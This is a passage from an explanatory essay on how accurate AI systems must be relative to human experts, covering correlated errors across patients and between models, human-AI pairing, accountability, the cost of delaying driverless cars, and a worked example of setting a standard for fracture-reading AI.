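The total number of mistakes will usually be 100, give or take ten. Now suppose that one AI system sees all thousand patients, who have the same condition, and has a 5% chance of a flaw that makes it treat every one of them wrongly. The average is only 50 mistakes, but the actual number will be either none or a thousand.

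Someone who cares only about the average number of mistakes should choose the AI. But a health service that can correct 100 mistakes might not cope with a thousand. If harm grew with the square of the number of mistakes, the AI would do about five times as much harm on average as the clinicians. Its chance of a flaw would have to fall from 5% to about 1% to match them, so scale would justify a much stricter standard.

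On the other hand, a flaw that affects everyone is easier to notice and stop. If the hospital checked results as it went and withdrew a faulty system after 100 patients, there would be at most 100 mistakes, and five on average. This works only when mistakes come to light quickly, and a missed cancer may not.

All or nothing is also the extreme case, because real patients differ and a system that fails with one may succeed with the next. For n patients and an error rate of p, the standard deviation is:

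√(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × r])

Here r is the correlation between mistakes on any two patients. With a thousand patients and a 5% error rate, the standard deviation of the number of mistakes is about 7 if r is 0 and 218 if r is 1. Even an r of 0.01 raises it to 23, more than twice the clinicians' figure.

Job applicants may face related decisions again and again. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied more than three million people whose applications went through algorithms from one company, pymetrics. Of those who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% for all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. In an earlier study of 108 large American firms, which probably shared few vendors, the pattern of rejections was consistent with independent decisions. Being rejected everywhere doesn't prove a mistake,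 since ten good judges would also agree about a weak applicant.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the worry about using one algorithm everywhere is exaggerated. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without one however employers choose. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find and remove. The first argument is a good one for jobs, where one applicant's loss is another's gain, but it doesn't carry over to medicine, where a missed fracture in one hospital doesn't give anybody a better diagnosis in another.

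### How far models share their mistakes

Shared mistakes also make second opinions less useful. Two clinicians who each independently miss 10% of cases will both miss only 1%. If an AI system misses 5%, an identical copy will miss the same 5%, so consulting the copy catches no more cases.

Two different models should do better than two copies. If each is wrong on a share p of cases and their errors have a correlation of r, the share that both get wrong is:

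p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, at which two models that each miss 5% would both miss:

0.05² + 0.39 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 2.1%

That is twice the 1% for the two clinicians, although each clinician makes twice as many mistakes as each model. But real clinicians find some of the same cases difficult. If their mistakes had a correlation of only 0.12, they would both miss about 2.1% of cases too.

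Kohli calculated that the nine models were worth about as much as two independent voters:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

On the same questions and two similar sets, people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, presumably in groups of the same size. The comparison probably favours people, because the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Adding more models hardly helps. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes by the same measure. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a different panel of ten was worth 3.5.

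The correlation between models' errors varies with the task and how researchers measure it. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between pairs of models solving calculation problems. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average of 0.77 between three older models forecasting events, and cites earlier research that found 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The 0.77 may overstate how much the models had in common, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

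Taking a majority vote among models can be less accurate than asking the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model got 90.5% right, while a majority vote got 84.3%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Fifteen independent voters with the models' average accuracy of about 75% would have reached about 98%, so low individual accuracy wasn't the main problem.

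More accurate models don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on one set of questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors. However, some wrong answers are more tempting than others, as 10 cents is for people asked the price of the ball in the bat-and-ball problem.

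Models may also fail together just because some questions are hard. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, adjusted for difficulty, most of the unexplained correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative. But they inferred difficulty from the models' own failures, so they would have counted a weakness shared by all the models as difficulty. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and found that it explained only a small part of the models' shared errors. Together, these results suggest that models share some difficulties that people don't have, though the two studies used different questions.

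Other difficulties are common to AI and people. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), five AI systems all failed to put the right diagnosis first in eight of 150 cases. In seven of those eight, every physician who answered also failed.

A person and a model still seem to make a better pair than two models. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), which found across 2,133 written cases that physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than models' errors did from one another. The pair's advantage is easy to lose if either sees the other's answer before giving its own. In a trial that Amoei and colleagues describe, a model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases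 when the model answered second, but in 3% when it answered first.

### Prediction, blame and repair

Human mistakes are fairly easy to anticipate. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out that people tend to go wrong at the edges of their knowledge or when they are tired, and that they often admit ignorance. Casinos therefore rotate their dealers, and surgical teams count their instruments. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models make mistakes at seemingly random points and sound just as confident when they do.

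The claim about randomness is too strong. The 15 models averaged 81% on Colombian labour law but 71% on procedural law, so their mistakes clustered somewhat by subject. The claim about confidence has more support. In SciPredict, for example, the models' own ratings did not indicate which of their predictions were right.

Suppose a junior doctor gets ten cases in 100 wrong but asks for help with eight of those ten, while an AI gets five wrong and never asks. If the help is always good, two of the doctor's mistakes reach patients and five of the AI's do. A hospital could reasonably prefer the less accurate doctor. But an AI that flagged four of its five mistakes would be better still, so the hospital should ask for reliable warnings, which may be easier to provide than perfect answers.

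Accountability is a weaker reason to demand greater accuracy from AI. When a doctor working alone misreads a scan, the patient knows whom to complain about. When the doctor has accepted an AI's reading, the doctor, the hospital and the developer can each blame one of the others. A more accurate AI would leave fewer patients in this position, but those patients would find it just as hard to get an answer. Amoei and colleagues propose giving named people the power to pause an AI tool and the duty to order a new audit after any major change. That would put somebody in charge, but it wouldn't settle who compensates the patient.

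AI systems are also easier to improve than people. A developer can correct a fault in every copy of a system at once, whereas medical authors cite their sources no more accurately than they did in the 1980s. It is therefore reasonable to expect more of next year's AI than of next year's doctors. But updates can also make things worse. Amoei and colleagues warn that a model can become more accurate overall while its remaining mistakes shift to the cases that clinicians also get wrong. The prospect of a better system next year is also a poor reason to refuse one that already performs better than the alternative.

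### The cost of waiting

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, estimated how many deaths such a refusal might cause on the roads. They compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting didn't reduce deaths under any of the conditions they examined. At best it led to a similar number of deaths, and at worst to more than half a million extra. In the short term, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in "nearly all conditions", according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

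A rough calculation shows what the conclusion depends on. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes a figure of 35,200 American road deaths in a year. If cars that were 10% safer did all the driving, they would prevent 3,520 of these deaths a year, or 35,200 over ten years. Cars that were 90% safer would prevent 31,680 a year, which is 28,160 more. Suppose that the better cars would be ready in ten years, but that crashes involving the early ones caused a backlash and delayed them. A delay of 15 months would cancel out the whole ten years' benefit:

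1.25 × 28,160 = 35,200

Early use could just as well bring the better cars sooner, because engineers would have more driving to learn from. Anyone who wants to wait therefore needs some evidence that early use would slow progress, not just that the first cars will sometimes crash. For Waymo, the choice between 10% and 75% is largely past, because its 82% reduction in injury crashes already falls between Kalra and Groves's two stricter thresholds.

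A modest standard may also be right where there is no expert to replace. Arvidsson and colleagues accept that a modestly accurate AI can be worth having if it saves staff time or gives more people access to care. A tool can also help clinicians without being very good. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), physicians who reviewed the records found 12.7% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had an AI assistant. If clinicians had been making such errors in 20 of every 100 visits, they would make them in about 17 with the assistant. The reviewers often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the exact figure is uncertain, but requiring near-perfection would mean rejecting the assistant and losing this reduction.

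An AI can fail even the standard of being "better than nothing". A person with chest pain who has no doctor might go to hospital out of worry, and an AI that wrongly reassured them would leave them worse off than if they had received no advice.

### Explanations from people and machines

People sometimes demand better explanations from AI as well as better results. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that this is a double standard based on an exaggerated idea of how transparent human decisions are. They would ask a machine for the sort of reasons people give each other, without insisting on an account of its inner workings. In 2022 Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard for some situations, including automated transport.

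The choice-blindness experiments that Buckner cites support Zerilli and colleagues' view of people. But people want explanations for different purposes. If a driverless car hits a cyclist, it may be enough for the cyclist's lawyer to learn that the car didn't detect her in time. An engineer who wants to prevent the next crash has to find out why, which can require details of the system's inner workings. Nobody can repair a human driver's brain in this way, and even if they could, it wouldn't help other drivers. With a fleet of identical cars, one good explanation could prevent many crashes, so it is reasonable to ask for a fuller explanation from the car than from a person.

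Machines can also be tested in ways that people would not accept. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 hiring models to see what would have happened if they had applied everywhere. In records of past decisions, the overall figures for Black applicants met the usual American guideline on discrimination, but about 11% of positions fell short of it when the researchers examined each one separately.

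Access for testing may often be worth more than an explanation, because a fluent explanation of a wrong decision could easily do harm.

### Choosing a standard

When choosing a standard, it helps to start with how the AI will be used and what would happen without it. Suppose a hospital wants AI to look for hip fractures on X-rays at night. Of every thousand patients, 50 have a fracture. The doctor on duty misses five of these and raises 19 false alarms, while the AI misses two and raises 95. A smaller hospital has nobody to read X-rays until morning, so at night it misses all 50.

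The next step is to decide how bad each type of error is. A false alarm might lead to an unnecessary scan, and a missed fracture might leave a patient walking on a broken hip. The table counts each false alarm as 1 and shows the total under two views of how much worse a miss is.

| Who reads the X-rays | Misses | False alarms | Total if a miss is 20 times as bad | Total if a miss is 50 times as bad |
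|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 5 | 19 | 119 | 269 |
| AI | 2 | 95 | 135 | 195 |
| Nobody | 50 | 0 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

The AI is better than the doctor only if a miss is more than about 25 times as bad as a false alarm. If the hospital settles on 20, it should require the AI to match the doctor by cutting its false alarms from 95 to 79. The smaller hospital could accept a much worse system, since even one that missed 25 fractures and raised 95 false alarms would score 595, well below the 1,000 for having nobody.

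The last step is to find out how many errors the doctor and the AI share. If both read every X-ray, they will still miss two fractures if the AI's two misses are among the doctor's five, and none if there is no overlap. In *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures*, only two of 197 fractures were missed by both the radiologist and the AI. That figure comes from combining their separate readings afterwards, so it doesn't show how well they would work together. If many hospitals buy the same AI, a faulty update could also cause the same misses in all of them. They could protect themselves by installing updates at different times.

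Amoei and colleagues propose an audit to measure shared errors before a hospital adopts an AI. Clinicians record their diagnoses without seeing the AI's, and the hospital then counts the cases that both got wrong. In their invented example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of 1,000 cases and the AI in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in:

0.095 × 0.075 ≈ 0.71%

The audit finds 1.5%, about twice as many. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting an AI if the shared errors exceed, for example, 1.2 times the number expected from independence. This limit would be hard to apply because, by their calculation, even a pair with independent errors would pass in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000. Few hospitals could check that many diagnoses, so they would have to pool their cases or accept a looser limit.

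The limit may also be the wrong one. Suppose the hospital in the example used the AI as a second reader, and another clinician correctly settled every disagreement. Mistakes would fall from 9.5% to 1.5%, even though the AI had failed the audit.
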